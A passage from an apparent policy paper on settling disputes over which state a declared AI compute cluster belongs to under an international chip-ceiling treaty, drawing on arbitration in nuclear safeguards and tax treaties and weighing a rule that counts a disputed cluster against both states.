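| Chemical weapons | 10 days to answer; a special session possible after 60 | The member states | Each state's own declaration stands |
| Nuclear safeguards | 30 days for each step in appointing arbitrators; none for a ruling | Two of three arbitrators | Exports stay in the sender's accounts until the recipient takes responsibility |
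| Paris Agreement credits | Correction in the state's next report | Nobody; experts recommend changes | The mismatch stays flagged |
| Tax treaties | Target of 24 months; arbitration after two or three years under some treaties | The two tax authorities, then arbitrators | Both states may tax the same profit |

The deadlines for conventional forces come from the *Protocol on the Joint Consultative Group*. The protocol also lets the group extend its own sessions, so starting quickly does little good if members can prolong the talks indefinitely.

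Nuclear safeguards agreements provide for binding arbitration, but Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*, found that neither the IAEA nor any state had ever invoked it, although the IAEA had reported six countries to the United Nations Security Council. They think a request would now be highly political and that losing could damage a party's reputation. The negotiators of the model agreement kept findings about possible diversion out of arbitration so that arbitrators could not weaken the IAEA's power to judge violations.

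A compute treaty should make the same distinction. It should allow arbitration over attribution only when at least one of the states has already declared the cluster. An undeclared cluster would go straight to the treaty's enforcement body. Otherwise, two states caught with an undeclared cluster could call it a disagreement about attribution and spend months in arbitration.

For declared clusters, a treaty could combine short deadlines with a binding decision:

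> If two Parties' declarations of a cluster conflict, both shall explain their positions within 5 days. If they do not agree within another 30 days, three arbitrators shall choose one Party's proposal within 30 days after that.

The procedure would take at most 65 days, whereas the average tax case takes 27 months. Both states would answer at once, so neither could wait for the other to go first. Choosing between two proposals would also discourage extreme claims, as it does in tax disputes.

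Even in 65 days, the enclave, running at half its peak 16-bit speed, could complete more than 270 training runs of the size that Scher and colleagues' draft would ban. Inspectors should therefore have access throughout the dispute, whichever state the cluster belongs to.

Gan's model gives another reason for speed. In the main example, the two countries can sustain their pause through month 18.9 if they respond to a secret advance as soon as they detect it. If they respond a month late, they can sustain it only through month 14.8, and if two months late, only through month 10.9. These dates depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs and describe a pause rather than a ceiling, but a dispute that delayed the response to a violation would have the same kind of effect.

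### Counting a disputed cluster against both states

Without an interim rule, each state can leave the enclave out of its own total until the dispute ends. The treaty could instead count it provisionally against both:

> While a dispute is open, the cluster counts toward the ceilings of both Parties. A Party over its ceiling for this reason need not remove chips, but may not add any.

In the example, the host state's count would be 200,000 and the home state's 1,100,000. Both would be 50,000 over their ceilings and unable to buy more chips. Both would therefore lose by delaying, and an even split would bring them back into compliance on the day they signed it. The rule would also reduce the incentive to invent a dispute, since neither state could use the disputed allowance for new chips.

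The double count is deliberate, so the secretariat would have to keep it out of published world totals. It could report 1,200,000 chips, of which 100,000 were in dispute.

One objection is that the rule treats states with good and bad claims alike. Even if the enclave plainly belongs in the home state's total, the host cannot expand until the home state concedes or the arbitrators rule. A rival could also try to start disputes to freeze other states' purchases. Limiting the rule to conflicts between the host's and home state's declarations would stop outsiders from doing this, but a home state could still do it to put pressure on its host.

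The pressure can also be uneven. If the home state's ceiling were 1,200,000 instead of 1,050,000, it could count the enclave and still add 100,000 chips. The home state would then lose little by waiting, but the host could add no chips and might accept a poor settlement or close the enclave.

Counting the cluster only against the host would be simpler, because its location is seldom in doubt. But the home state would then benefit from every month of delay. Continuing to count the cluster against whichever state last declared it would avoid sudden changes after a sale, but would not help with a new cluster that neither state had declared.

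On balance, counting the cluster against both states is the better interim rule if it only blocks new chips and the arbitrators have a firm deadline. A state with a good claim would then go about two months without new chips. If the arbitrators miss their deadline, the cluster should count toward the host alone until they rule. Otherwise, a home state with unused room under its limit could block the host from adding chips indefinitely.
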